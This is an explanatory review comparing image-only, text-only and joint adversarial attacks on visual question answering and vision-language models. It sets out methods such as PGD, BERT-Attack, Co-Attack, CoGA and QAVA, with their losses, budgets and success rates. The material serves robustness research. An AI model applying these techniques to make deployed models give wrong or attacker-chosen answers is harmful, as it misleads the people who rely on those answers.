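# Comparing image, text and joint adversarial attacks on visual question answering

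## Visual question answering and the ways to attack it

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For instance, given a photograph of a pizza and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", a system has to return a short answer such as "6". This question comes from *VQA* by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), who proposed the task in its open-ended form and collected the first large dataset for it.

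The system takes an image and a question, so an attacker who wants it to answer wrongly can alter the pixels, reword the question, or do both. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. A single-modality attack alters only the image or only the question, while a joint attack (also called "multimodal" or "bi-modal") may alter both. Papers on joint attacks usually report that altering both works better than altering one. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers ran the comparison, and understanding the comparison requires some familiarity with the datasets, the standard attacks and the models.

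### The datasets and the VQA score

Agrawal and colleagues gathered their questions by telling crowd workers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with something any person could answer while looking at the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. People often disagree, and sometimes several of them are right: "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all describe the same wall. The scoring rule therefore gives credit according to how many of the ten people gave the same answer as the model:

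$$\text{VQA score} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

where *n* is the number of matching human answers. The official code compares exact strings after some cleaning (lower case, digits in place of number words, no articles), which is workable because about 89% of the human answers are a single word. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the code also applies the formula to every possible group of nine annotators out of the ten and averages the results. In practice an answer that four or more people gave scores 100%, one that three people gave scores 90%, and the figures for two people and for one are 60% and 30%. So the score is a graded quantity, and anyone who wants to count an attack as having worked or failed must first decide where to cut it.

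Most attack papers use the second version of this dataset, VQAv2. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built it because models were doing well on the original without making much use of the image. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that began "How many". They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must then get one of the pair wrong. *Towards Models that Can See and Read* (2023) lists 204,721 images and 1,105,904 questions in VQAv2. Attack researchers tend to draw from the validation portion, which has 214,354 of those questions.

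The balancing reduced the bias in the questions but did not remove it. A model given only the question scored 48% on the original dataset and 43% on VQAv2 after training on it, compared with 59% for the best model that also received the image. Those scores are from 2016 and later models scored much higher, but the bias is a property of the data. Attacking the image presumably has little effect when the wording of the question alone gives away the answer.

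TextVQA, the other dataset that recurs in the experiments, is by contrast hard to answer from the question alone. In *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) collected 45,336 questions that require reading text in an image, using 28,408 images of things like billboards and traffic signs. A typical question asks for the brand of a box of crayons or the number on a license plate. Only 5.55% of the questions have "yes" or "no" as the majority answer, and a question-only model answered about 8% correctly, compared with 85% for people. Questions are short in both datasets, averaging 7.18 words in TextVQA and 6.29 in VQAv2, which matters for attacks that replace words.

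### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a change too small to see that flips a network's prediction. The change has to be found by search, because random noise of the same size does not generally flip the prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies these attacks as evasion, in which the attacker modifies the input to a finished model without altering its training or weights.

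For a model with two inputs the definition needs two limits. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, write the attacker's problem as follows. Given an image *I*, a question *T* and the correct answer *y*, find an altered pair (*I′*, *T′*) for which the victim model *S*, the model the attack is meant to fool, gives something other than *y*:

$$S(I', T') \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I' - I\|_\infty < \sigma_i, \quad \cos\big(U(T'), U(T)\big) > \sigma_s$$

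The two conditions on the right are the perturbation budget, the limit on how far an attack may change an input. The image condition uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change made to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by up to 16. The question condition uses a sentence encoder *U*, a network that turns a sentence into a vector of numbers, and requires the vectors for the old and new questions to point in nearly the same direction. Some papers cap the number of replaced words as well, or instead. The formula does not define which value of σ<sub>i</sub> corresponds to which value of σ<sub>s</sub>, so any claim that the image and question budgets are equal needs its own justification.

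An image-only attack is the special case in which *T′* = *T*, and a text-only attack is the one in which *I′* = *I*.

### Changing the pixels

The standard way to search for an adversarial image is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

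Here *x* is the original image, *x<sup>t</sup>* the image after *t* steps, θ the weights of the network, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer *y*. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. At each step the attacker computes the gradient to find whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of that effect, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the boundary.

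With a budget of 16/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value of 120 rises to 122, 124 and so on if the gradient keeps pointing upward. It reaches the limit of 136 after eight steps and stays there however long the attack continues. The change to each value is faint, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the attacker moves all of them at once in whichever direction harms the model's performance most.

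The fast gradient sign method from Goodfellow and colleagues applies the same idea in a single step that uses the full budget. Mądry and colleagues argued that the iterated version is about as strong as any gradient-based attack can be. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers large enough to justify the extra restarts. These experiments used small image classifiers and measured the loss on the network whose gradients the attacker was using, so they don't show whether the resulting images also fool other networks.

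Applying PGD to VQA often requires a different loss. Attackers may have only a general-purpose pre-trained model with no output for VQA answers, so there is no answer score to lower. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) presents Co-Attack, which instead pushes the model's internal representation of the perturbed input away from its representation of the clean one. Co-Attack disrupted several models with a budget of only 2/255 and ten iterations. *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does something similar at every layer of the image encoder and of the part of the network that combines image and text. It also adds a loss term that makes the model worse at filling in the correct answer when it is blanked out of a sentence.

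### Changing the words

Gradients are of less direct help with a question, because there is no such thing as moving "pizza" up by two steps. Most attacks on text swap whole words. The method that VQA researchers borrow most is BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, which uses the language model BERT to suggest the replacements. It works in four stages:

1. Rank the words. The attacker hides one word at a time and records how far the victim's score for the correct answer falls. The bigger the fall, the more the answer depends on that word.
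2. Propose substitutes. BERT receives the whole sentence and returns its most likely words at the chosen position. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible at this stage. If they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT would find "dog" just as good.
3. Filter. The attacker drops function words such as "the" and rejects sentences whose similarity to the original, as a sentence encoder measures it, falls below a threshold.
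4. Try the survivors on the victim. If the answer changes, the attack is over. Otherwise the attacker keeps the substitute that lowered the correct score most and goes on to the next word in the ranking.

For the pizza question, "slices" would probably rank high, and BERT might offer "pieces", which keeps the question's meaning, or "boxes", which changes it. The filter is supposed to reject replacements like "boxes", but it is crude. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they removed antonyms only when attacking sentiment classifiers. A question about the man on the left can therefore become one about the man on the right, and the model's new answer may be correct. A change is answer-preserving if a person would still give the original answer, and not every substitution that passes the filter meets that condition.

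Short sentences make this worse. On fake-news articles averaging 885 words, BERT-Attack replaced 1.1% of the words and kept a sentence-encoder similarity of 0.81. On one-sentence statements of about eight words, from a dataset where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, it replaced 12.4% of the words and similarity dropped to 0.40. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 89.4% to 7.4%, with about 16 queries per example. VQA questions are shorter still, so replacing a single word changes about a sixth of the average VQAv2 question.

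The VQA papers adapt the recipe in different ways. Zhang and colleagues replace one token, choosing from ten candidates the one that shifts the model's internal representation furthest. VQAttack, which does not need to query the victim model, gets its candidates from BERT but ranks them by gradient. It computes the direction in the space of word representations that would do the most damage, then picks the candidate closest to that direction among those that pass the similarity threshold.

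### Access to the victim, and counting successes

Which of these methods an attacker can use depends on their access to the victim model. With full (white-box) access, they know the model's weights and can compute its gradients, so PGD works without modification. With query access, they can submit inputs and see the answers, sometimes with confidence scores. The original BERT-Attack needs those scores to rank words and to choose among substitutes that fail to change the answer.

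A transfer attack requires neither. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model they can inspect, then tries it on the victim model. This can work because different networks share weaknesses, as the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples found. Success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. When Yin and colleagues used the pre-trained model TCL as the surrogate in their VQAttack experiments, they fooled a VQA system built on TCL on 76% of the VQAv2 examples. The figure was 58% against ALBEF, a close relative of TCL, and 22% against the less similar ViLT.

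Some attacks combine more than one kind of access. VLATTACK computes its image perturbations on a public pre-trained model, as in a transfer attack, but also queries the fine-tuned victim after each attempt to see whether it can stop. Differences between its results and those of a pure transfer attack would reflect access as much as modality.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested examples on which the attack produces a wrong answer. The tested examples are normally ones the model answered correctly before the attack, so that the attack isn't credited with mistakes the model would have made anyway. This makes ASR different from the loss of accuracy. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attack turns 350 of those answers wrong, accuracy falls by 35 percentage points, but the ASR is 50%.

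VQAttack drew 6,000 examples from VQAv2 and 1,000 from TextVQA, and kept only those that all five victim models had answered with the top-scoring human answer. This makes the models comparable but biases the sample toward questions that are easy for all of them. VQAttack counted an attack as successful only if the new answer was outside the set of correct answers, so a switch from one acceptable answer to another did not count. Other papers select examples and define success differently, which explains some of the disagreement between results.

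### The models under attack

The experiments from 2020 to 2024 mostly concern models of moderate size, pre-trained on large collections of captioned images and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues sort these models into two families.

Fused models contain a component that processes image and text together. In ALBEF and TCL, an image encoder and a text encoder produce separate representations, and a third network, the multimodal encoder, merges them. ViLT feeds pieces of the image and words of the question into one shared Transformer encoder, the type of network behind most modern language models. A final layer then uses the output at one special position to choose an answer from a list. This shared processing matters to an attacker because it makes the effect of a pixel change depend on the question.

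Aligned models, of which CLIP is the standard example, have an image encoder and a text encoder but no component that merges the two. They are trained to give an image and a matching caption similar representations, and they output only a similarity score. CLIP on its own can therefore match images with captions but cannot answer questions. Zhang and colleagues could test their attack, Co-Attack, on CLIP only through retrieval. They tested it on ALBEF and TCL through retrieval, locating an object from a description, and judging whether a sentence follows from an image. Co-Attack is the most common joint baseline in later VQA papers, but its original evidence comes from these related tasks, not VQA.

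Chat-style vision-language models are the newer design and the one most people now use. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how an encoder turns the image into a representation, a fusion step combines it with the text, and a large language model writes the reply word by word. Because the reply is free text, checking it against a list of answers is not enough to decide whether it is wrong. These models also inherit weaknesses from their components. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had no access to the internals of Google's chatbot Bard but got it to misdescribe images they had optimised against surrogate image encoders.

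### What a comparison has to hold equal

A joint attack can change both the image and the question, but it can also leave either one unchanged. Under the same limits, every image-only or text-only attack is therefore a permissible joint attack, so a perfect search over both inputs would do at least as well as a perfect search over one.

Real searches are far from perfect, so the advantage of perturbing both inputs can vanish or reverse. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which perturbing the image alone flips ALBEF's prediction of whether a sentence follows from a picture, but adding an independently built text perturbation makes the attack fail. They call this effect "1+1<1". It makes sense for fused models, because an image perturbation tuned to one sentence may do little, or even work against the attack, once the sentence changes.

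A joint attack may score higher in an experiment because the changes to the image and the text interact. It may also score higher because it was allowed more total change, a better search procedure or more tries at each example, or because the experiment used a favorable victim model or a loose definition of a wrong answer. The attack success rate (ASR) alone does not show which of these explains the result, so a claim that a joint attack beats a single-modality one has to be read alongside what the experiment held equal.

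## The case that attacking both inputs is stronger

An ideal attacker who can change both the image and the text can never do worse than one limited to a single input. Supporters of joint attacks claim that real algorithms, though imperfect, also benefit from changing both, at least when they coordinate the two changes.

### A larger set of options

A definition from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, makes the logical argument exact. They studied image classifiers, but the definition works for any input. Let *S* be the set of changes the attacker may make. The error rate of a model *f* under attack is

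$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S}\ \mathbb{1}\{f(x+r) \neq y\}\Big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer, and 0 if none does. *R* is therefore the share of examples on which an ideal attacker succeeds. Enlarging *S* can raise the term from 0 to 1 but cannot lower it.

For VQA, let *S<sub>I</sub>* be the permitted image changes and *S<sub>T</sub>* the permitted text changes, each including the option of changing nothing. A joint attacker chooses from all pairings of the two, so

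$$\max\{R(S_I),\, R(S_T)\} \;\le\; R(S_I \cup S_T) \;\le\; R(S_I \times S_T)$$

Either-or success is the share of examples on which the image attack alone or the text attack alone succeeds. It represents an attacker who picks the more vulnerable input for each example but never alters both. If the image attack works on 40 questions out of 100 and the text attack on 30, with 15 in common, either-or success is 55%. A joint attack can exceed 55% only if it succeeds on some questions where both single attacks fail.

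There is good reason to expect such questions. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10 points, the best image change cuts that lead by 7, the best text change cuts it by 6, and the effects add up. Neither attack succeeds alone, but together they cut 13 points, which is enough to change the answer. However, the attacker in this example uses the full budget on both inputs. With half of each budget, the joint attack would cut only 6.5 points, less than the image attack alone at full budget.

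Tramèr and Boneh proved a general version of this. Against a linear classifier, an attacker who divides one budget between two kinds of norm-bounded pixel noise does as well as one who picks the better kind for each image. But when they combined pixel noise with small rotations and shifts, dividing the budget was strictly stronger in a simple statistical model, even though the classifier was still linear. So whether mixing helps depends on the kinds of change involved. Their theorems do not cover pixel changes combined with word changes. Fused models are also far from linear, since the effect of a pixel change depends on the question, so a joint attack could have more or less effect than the sum of its parts.

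### When two changes cancel

*R* describes ideal attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, uses the same reasoning to check real ones. An attack with a larger distortion allowance is strictly stronger, so if the success rate falls as the allowance grows, "the attack is likely flawed". By this standard, a joint attack that scores below a single-modality attack is evidence of a poor search, and we learn little from it about how vulnerable the model is. This is a fair defence of the logical claim, but it means that no experiment could count against the claim, and it gives no assurance that any particular joint algorithm is worth using.

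The most common fault in the search is to build the two changes separately. The "1+1<1" example from Zhang and colleagues, in which a text change spoils a successful image attack, has a simple geometric explanation. Think of the model's internal representation of an image-text pair as a point in space. Changing the image moves the point along one arrow and changing the text moves it along another. To a first approximation, changing both moves it along the sum of the two. If each arrow has length 1 and the angle between them is β, the point travels

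$$\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\beta}$$

This distance is 2 when the arrows point the same way and about 1.4 when they are at right angles. At 120° it is exactly 1, so the second change adds nothing, and at 150° it is about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured these angles for pairs of independently built perturbations on a visual entailment dataset, where the model judges whether a sentence follows from an image. The angles were spread from 0° to 180°, so some pairs reinforced each other and others largely cancelled.

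Co-Attack, the proposed remedy, alters the text first and then builds the image change around it. It uses this order because pixels, unlike words, can be adjusted in small steps to suit the altered text. For a fused model, *M*(*I*, *T*) denotes the representation that the multimodal encoder produces from image *I* and text *T*.

1. With the original image in place, replace one word so that *M* moves as far as possible from its original position. This gives the altered text *T′*.
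2. Hold *T′* fixed and use projected gradient descent to find the altered image *I′* that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(M(I',T'),\, M(I,T')\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(I',T'),\, M(I,T)\big)$$

Here 𝓛 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two outputs differ, and Zhang and colleagues set α to 3. The first term rewards the image change for moving the representation away from where the text change left it. Alone, it would reward a move in any direction, including back to the starting point, which is the cancellation the attack is meant to avoid. The second term prevents this by rewarding distance from the clean pair. In their tests, the attack was weaker with α at 0, and any value from 1 to 5 worked about equally well. The angles between the two changes also shifted to mostly below 90°.

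CLIP has no merged representation, so the second stage pushes the altered image's representation away from those of both the original image and the altered text. In either version, the attacker picks the new word before altering the image, so the word choice cannot take the image changes into account.

Coordinating the image and text changes helped most of the time. On visual entailment, where the attacks targeted the models' answer scores directly, separately built changes succeeded on 70.57% of examples against ALBEF and 66.46% against TCL. Co-Attack raised these figures to 79.27% and 76.43%, though an image-only attack had already reached 77.30% on ALBEF. Results were less consistent on retrieval, where the model matches images with captions. Co-Attack gained 22 percentage points on one measure for CLIP, but on ALBEF with the MSCOCO dataset it scored 58.84% on first-caption retrieval,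 slightly below the 60.54% for uncoordinated changes.

### Evidence from related tasks

Before designing Co-Attack, Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of attacks on the text, the image or both, with the image and text changes built separately. The attacks tried to disrupt either the separate representations from the image and text encoders or the merged one from the multimodal encoder. They targeted either the full output or only the part at a special summary position that the model uses for its predictions. The image change was limited to 2/255 and the text change to one word. The table gives the attack success rates on visual entailment, in percent.

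| Model | Target of the attack | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALBEF | Separate, summary position | 26.65 | 25.52 | 38.99 |
| ALBEF | Separate, full output | 20.74 | 31.78 | 39.53 |
| ALBEF | Merged, summary position | 34.36 | 39.51 | 50.90 |
| ALBEF | Merged, full output | 33.17 | 42.28 | 52.72 |
| TCL | Separate, summary position | 28.34 | 29.78 | 42.39 |
| TCL | Separate, full output | 27.20 | 18.98 | 36.60 |
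| TCL | Merged, summary position | 37.00 | 32.33 | 48.87 |
| TCL | Merged, full output | 37.23 | 32.91 | 49.92 |

Changing both inputs is the strongest attack in every row of the table. It is also the strongest in every comparison on retrieval and on visual grounding, the task of locating a described object in an image. The margins are smaller on grounding. With the full merged output as the target, changing both inputs reaches 19.21% on the validation images, against 15.97% for the image alone and 9.82% for the text alone. A joint attack also has a practical advantage, because the attacker does not have to know in advance which input is weaker. In the table, when the attack targets the merged output, the weaker input is the image for ALBEF and the text for TCL.

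Some of these gains could come from examples where changing the image alone or the text alone would have been enough. The share of examples on which at least one single-input attack succeeds can be as high as the sum of the two attacks' success rates, if they never succeed on the same example. For the full merged output of ALBEF, that sum is 75.45%, well above the joint attack's 52.72%. The entailment results are therefore consistent with a joint attack that never needed both changes.

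The retrieval results are harder to explain that way. In one experiment, ALBEF retrieved captions for Flickr30K images while the attacks targeted the summary position of the separate representations. With a cutoff of ten captions, the text attack succeeded on 1.10% of images, the image attack on 29.40% and the two together on 43.20%. At most 30.50% of the images could have been vulnerable to at least one attack on its own, so on at least 12.7% only the joint attack succeeded. This is the paper's best evidence that the two changes combine, even though the researchers did not coordinate them.

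Zhang and colleagues did not test VQA, so it is uncertain how far their result carries over. Retrieval models score how well an image and a caption match, so altering both to make them match less is a natural way to cause a failure. A VQA model instead has to produce an answer, and a question does not describe its image the way a caption does.

In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended this coordination, again on retrieval and with the same budgets. They found that an image pushed away from one of its captions often moves closer to another caption of the same picture, and that this accounted for about half of the failures when they transferred attacks to other models. Their attack, SGA, therefore uses about five captions per image and copies of the image at five sizes. It alters the captions, then alters the image to move it away from all of them, and finally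 revises the caption using the altered image. With full access to ALBEF, the success rates for first-place caption retrieval were 11.57% for text alone, 52.45% for the image alone, 65.69% for image and text attacks built separately and used together, 77.16% for Co-Attack and 97.24% for SGA. Some of SGA's gain over Co-Attack presumably comes from the additional captions, which the other attacks did not use.

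Lu and colleagues concluded that attacking both inputs is consistently more effective in transfer attacks as well, but their own figures contain exceptions. When they built attacks on ALBEF and tried them on a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, text changes alone succeeded on 32.69% of examples and Co-Attack on only 25.12%. SGA succeeded on 34.93%, a small gain over text alone for altering the image as well. An attacker with query access could avoid such reversals by trying each change alone, then both, and keeping whatever worked. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker gets no feedback from the victim model and so can't tell when the two changes are badly matched.

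The earliest of these experiments used a classification task closer in form to VQA. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues attacked six models that label memes as hateful or harmless from the picture and its caption. The dataset includes memes that share a caption but have opposite labels because the pictures differ, so a model cannot rely on the words alone. Evtimov and colleagues altered the pictures with projected gradient descent and the captions with typos, emojis, unusual fonts and split words. For the joint attack, they paired the finished picture with the finished caption.

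Joint attacks reportedly caused errors in up to 73% of cases, against averages of 45% for image attacks and 30% for text attacks. These numbers are not directly comparable. The 73% is for one model, ConcatBERT, and an attacker who has the training dataset but not the victim model. The 45% is an average over several models for an attacker who has the victim's image-processing component. The 30% is the upper end of a range that includes attacks with full access to the victim and attacks that scramble the caption beyond recognition.

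A fairer comparison keeps the attacker's access fixed. When the attacker had only the training dataset, image attacks flipped 44% of the originally correct labels on average and text attacks flipped 16–19%. The joint attack flipped 73% on ConcatBERT and 67% on another model, MMBT. Evtimov and colleagues note that neither model had stood out as especially weak under single-modality attacks, which suggests that combining the attacks caused much of the effect. Nobody had coordinated the image and text changes, yet the joint attack still had this effect, so the changes cannot usually have cancelled each other out.

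The advantage of attacking both inputs depended on the attacker being limited in some way. With full access, changing only the image flipped 98% of correct labels on the models whose image component was trained along with the rest, so attacking the text as well could add little. The image budget was also generous, at 0.1 in the L-infinity norm. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this is about 25/255, more than ten times what Zhang and colleagues allowed. The models were only 59–63% accurate on a task with two possible answers, so many of their correct labels may have been easy to flip.

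### A coordinated attack on VQA

Papers on joint attacks, including VLATTACK and VQAttack, have since reported gains on VQA itself. *CoGA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*) makes the most developed recent case for coordinating the image and text attacks. (The attack appears as GMAttack in one of the paper's figures.) CoGA assumes that the attacker has the victim model's image and text encoders but not the components that combine their outputs and produce an answer. This is plausible, since many systems build on public encoders and keep the rest private.

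CoGA reverses Co-Attack's order. It alters the image first and then uses the altered image to choose the words.

1. Ten steps of projected gradient descent, with a budget of 8/255, push the image's representation away from its original position and from the representation of the original question.
2. The attacker hides each word of the question in turn and measures how far the remaining sentence lies from the original question and from the altered image. These two distances together decide which words to replace first.
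3. BERT proposes substitutes. The attacker collects sentences with one changed word, then sentences with two, and so on until there are at least ten candidates.
4. The attacker keeps the candidate *T′* with the highest score:

$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}\big(E_T(T'),\, E_I(I')\big) - (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}\big(E_T(T'),\, E_T(T)\big)$$

*E<sub>I</sub>* and *E<sub>T</sub>* are the image and text encoders, and Wu and colleagues set β to 0.7. The score favours sentences that are far from the altered image and close in meaning to the original question. The text change now depends on the image change, which depends on the original text.

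They illustrate this with a photograph of giraffes and the question "how many giraffes can been seen", to which the model correctly answers "two". Replacing "seen" with "like", altering the image, or doing both leaves the answer unchanged. CoGA replaces "seen" with "watched" and alters the image, and the model answers "one". A person would still say "two", so the correct answer has not changed. Unlike in the example where a text change undid a successful image attack, neither change worked alone here. Choosing a different word, taking the altered image into account, was enough to make the combination work.

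On VQAv2 the success rates were as follows, in percent. The image column gives the best of three image-only methods.

| Victim model | Text only (BERT-Attack) | Best image only | Co-Attack | CoGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALBEF | 60.26 | 49.68 | 46.50 | 66.86 |
| BLIP | 21.04 | 15.89 | 14.24 | 44.10 |

CoGA leads on both models, and by a large margin on BLIP, where its rate exceeds even the sum of the two single-modality rates (36.93%). Switching between those two baselines therefore could not have matched it. However, the surplus may not come from the interaction of image and text. CoGA chooses among at least ten complete sentences and has no fixed limit on the number of changed words, and either of these could make its text change stronger than the baseline's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pool of candidates includes more sentences with several replacements, which often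 stray from the original meaning.

Co-Attack, an established joint attack, does worse than changing the text alone, by about 14 points on ALBEF and 7 on BLIP, and worse than the best image-only attack as well. A supporter of joint attacks can reply, with some grounds, that this is a failure of search. Wu and colleagues describe Co-Attack as having similar encoder-level information to CoGA, which would deprive it of the merged representation it was designed to disrupt in fused models. But the result does mean that joint attacks are not stronger in general on VQA, and that the claim can only be true of well-coordinated ones.

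Wu and colleagues also tried to measure how much the coordination contributes, using ALBEF on visual entailment. They varied β together with the weight on the term that pushes the image away from the text. The attack succeeded on 30.41% of examples with both at zero, and on 36.51% with their chosen settings. Attacking the text before the image lowered the success rate. These gains are modest, and they don't come only from coordination. Raising β gives the text attack better guidance from the image, but it also weakens the pressure to keep the new sentence close to the old one, so the attacker has more freedom to change the wording.

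Coordinating the image and text changes did not remove all of the attack's limits. For instance, it failed to change the model's answer about the colour of some pink roses, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the strong link an obvious visual feature creates between image and text. Success rates were also lower on the chat-style models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, Fang, Fang and Wang (2026) also argue for joint attacks on such models, and they add a loss term meant to make the image and text changes reinforce each other.

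## The case that one input carries most of the weakness

If nearly all of a model's weakness lay in one of its two inputs, an attacker would gain little by changing the other as well. Some researchers think this is roughly true and that the weak input is the image. Others argue that the text matters more than the usually low success rates of text attacks suggest.

### Attacking the vision encoder alone

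The image is arguably the weaker input because an attacker can search for an attack by adjusting a great many pixel values in tiny steps, whereas a VQA question has about six words and few acceptable substitutes for each. The image also enters the model through a vision encoder, which is usually much smaller than the language model and is often public.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, built an attack that uses only this encoder. In the four chat-style models they tested, it accounts for between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. Their untargeted attack looks for the altered image *I′*, within the budget, that maximises

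$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(v(I'),\, v(I)\big)$$

where *v* is the vision encoder and MSE is the mean squared difference between its two outputs. The search starts from a copy of the image with a trace of random noise, because at the original image the difference is zero and the gradient gives no direction. The prompt and the language model play no part in it.

Zini and colleagues ran 50 attack steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They then asked each model for a one-sentence description and had a separate language model judge whether its meaning had changed. With a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255), the attack succeeded on 93.0% of images against Phi-3.5-Vision, 93.7% against Qwen2.5-VL and 99.8% against both Granite-Vision and FastVLM. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack took about 100 seconds per image, while a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without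 success.

Making a model describe a different, randomly chosen image was much harder. At the same budget, this worked on 2.0% of images for Phi-3.5-Vision and 41.2% for Granite-Vision, and the other two models fell in between. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer does not need that much control, so the untargeted rates are the ones that matter for VQA.

However, Zini and colleagues did not attack the text, so their experiment cannot show that the image is the weaker input. Their task also depends more on the image than many VQA questions do, because a request to describe a picture gives no hint of the answer, while the wording of those questions often does.

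### When the user asks the question

A more practical argument is that an attacker may control only one input. Someone who posts a doctored photograph online may have no control over what other people later ask a model about it. This attacker cannot carry out a joint attack, so an image-only test is the realistic one and the success rate of a joint attack is irrelevant to this threat.

The image attack then has a harder job, because one altered image has to work for questions the attacker has not seen. Let *q* be a question that a user might ask about image *I*, *y<sub>q</sub>* its correct answer and *r* a permitted change to the pixels. Then

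$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_r\, \mathbb{1}\{f(I+r,\,q) \neq y_q\}\Big] \;\ge\; \max_r\, \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbb{1}\{f(I+r,\,q) \neq y_q\}\Big]$$

The left side is the success rate of an ideal attacker who knows each question and can make a separate image for it. The right side is the rate for an attacker who must choose one image in advance. If the gap were large, the usual image-only scores would overstate the danger in the situation this argument relies on.

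*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) was an early attempt to close the gap. Even a baseline in that work, which optimised the image against several prompts at once, made the model answer "unknown" to 86% of questions specific to the image. A later attack, QAVA, aims at wrong answers in general instead of one fixed reply. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, developed it mainly on InstructBLIP, a chat-style model with a component called the Q-Former between the vision encoder and the language model. The Q-Former combines the image features with the question and outputs a small set of vectors for the language model to use. The attack has three steps:

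1. Draw some questions at random from the VQAv2 validation set. Most have nothing to do with the image.
2. Run the clean image through the Q-Former with each question and record the outputs.
3. Use projected gradient descent (PGD), with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, to find one altered image whose outputs differ as much as possible from the recorded ones across all the questions.

The test used 1,600 questions, 50 for each of 32 images. The table shows the VQA score after each attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the score was 78.00. The middle column gives results for a conventional attack on the model's final answer, and the right column gives results for the attack on the Q-Former.

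| Questions used to build the image | Attack on the final answer | Attack on the Q-Former |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 50 test questions | 42.41 | 44.41 |
| 25 random questions | 54.53 | 44.07 |
| 10 random questions | 57.61 | 44.85 |
| 1 random question | 62.81 | 45.70 |

Knowing the questions improves the conventional attack by at least 12 points. It makes almost no difference to the attack on the Q-Former, where a single irrelevant question works nearly as well as 25. Zhang, Xie and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why irrelevant questions work. The altered image may damage the visual features so badly that the Q-Former has little to extract for any question.

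The result also held on VizWiz, a dataset with one question per image. QAVA lowered the score from 33.08 to 10.69 without access to the question, and a conventional attack that used the question lowered it to 10.48. By these numbers, an image-only attacker is almost as effective without knowing what people will ask.

But the damage varied by question type. Scores on yes/no questions fell from 94.29 to 73.83, while scores on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number fell from 66.98 to 22.11. Some of the remaining yes/no accuracy presumably comes from guessing, which no change to the image can prevent.

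The damage also depended on whether the attacked model shared components with the model used to build the images. Images built on BLIP-2, an older model with the same kind of Q-Former, lowered InstructBLIP's score to between 45 and 48, about as far as images built on InstructBLIP itself. LLaVA has a different vision encoder and no Q-Former. The images lowered its score from 78 to between 64 and 69, even with two additions meant to improve transfer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues did not test a text-only or joint attack for comparison.

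In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the stricter goal of making the model reply with one chosen sentence, character for character, whatever the question. On VQAv2, with a budget of 16/255, ordinary PGD achieved this against InternVL-2.5 on 92.0% of the questions used to build the images. The rate fell to 65.4% when they reworded the question and 15.0% when they replaced it with an unrelated one. A user can therefore unintentionally spoil an image attack by rephrasing the question, much as a badly matched text change does in the "1+1<1" cases.

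Wang and colleagues found that the attack carried over to new questions when the model's attention stayed mostly on the image while it wrote the reply. They added a penalty whenever image tokens received less than 1.5 times the average attention of text tokens. Success rates rose to 96.8% on the original questions, 96.0% on reworded ones and 87.0% on unrelated ones. So plain PGD failed largely because of how it searched for a perturbation, which is the same argument that supporters of joint attacks use to defend Co-Attack.

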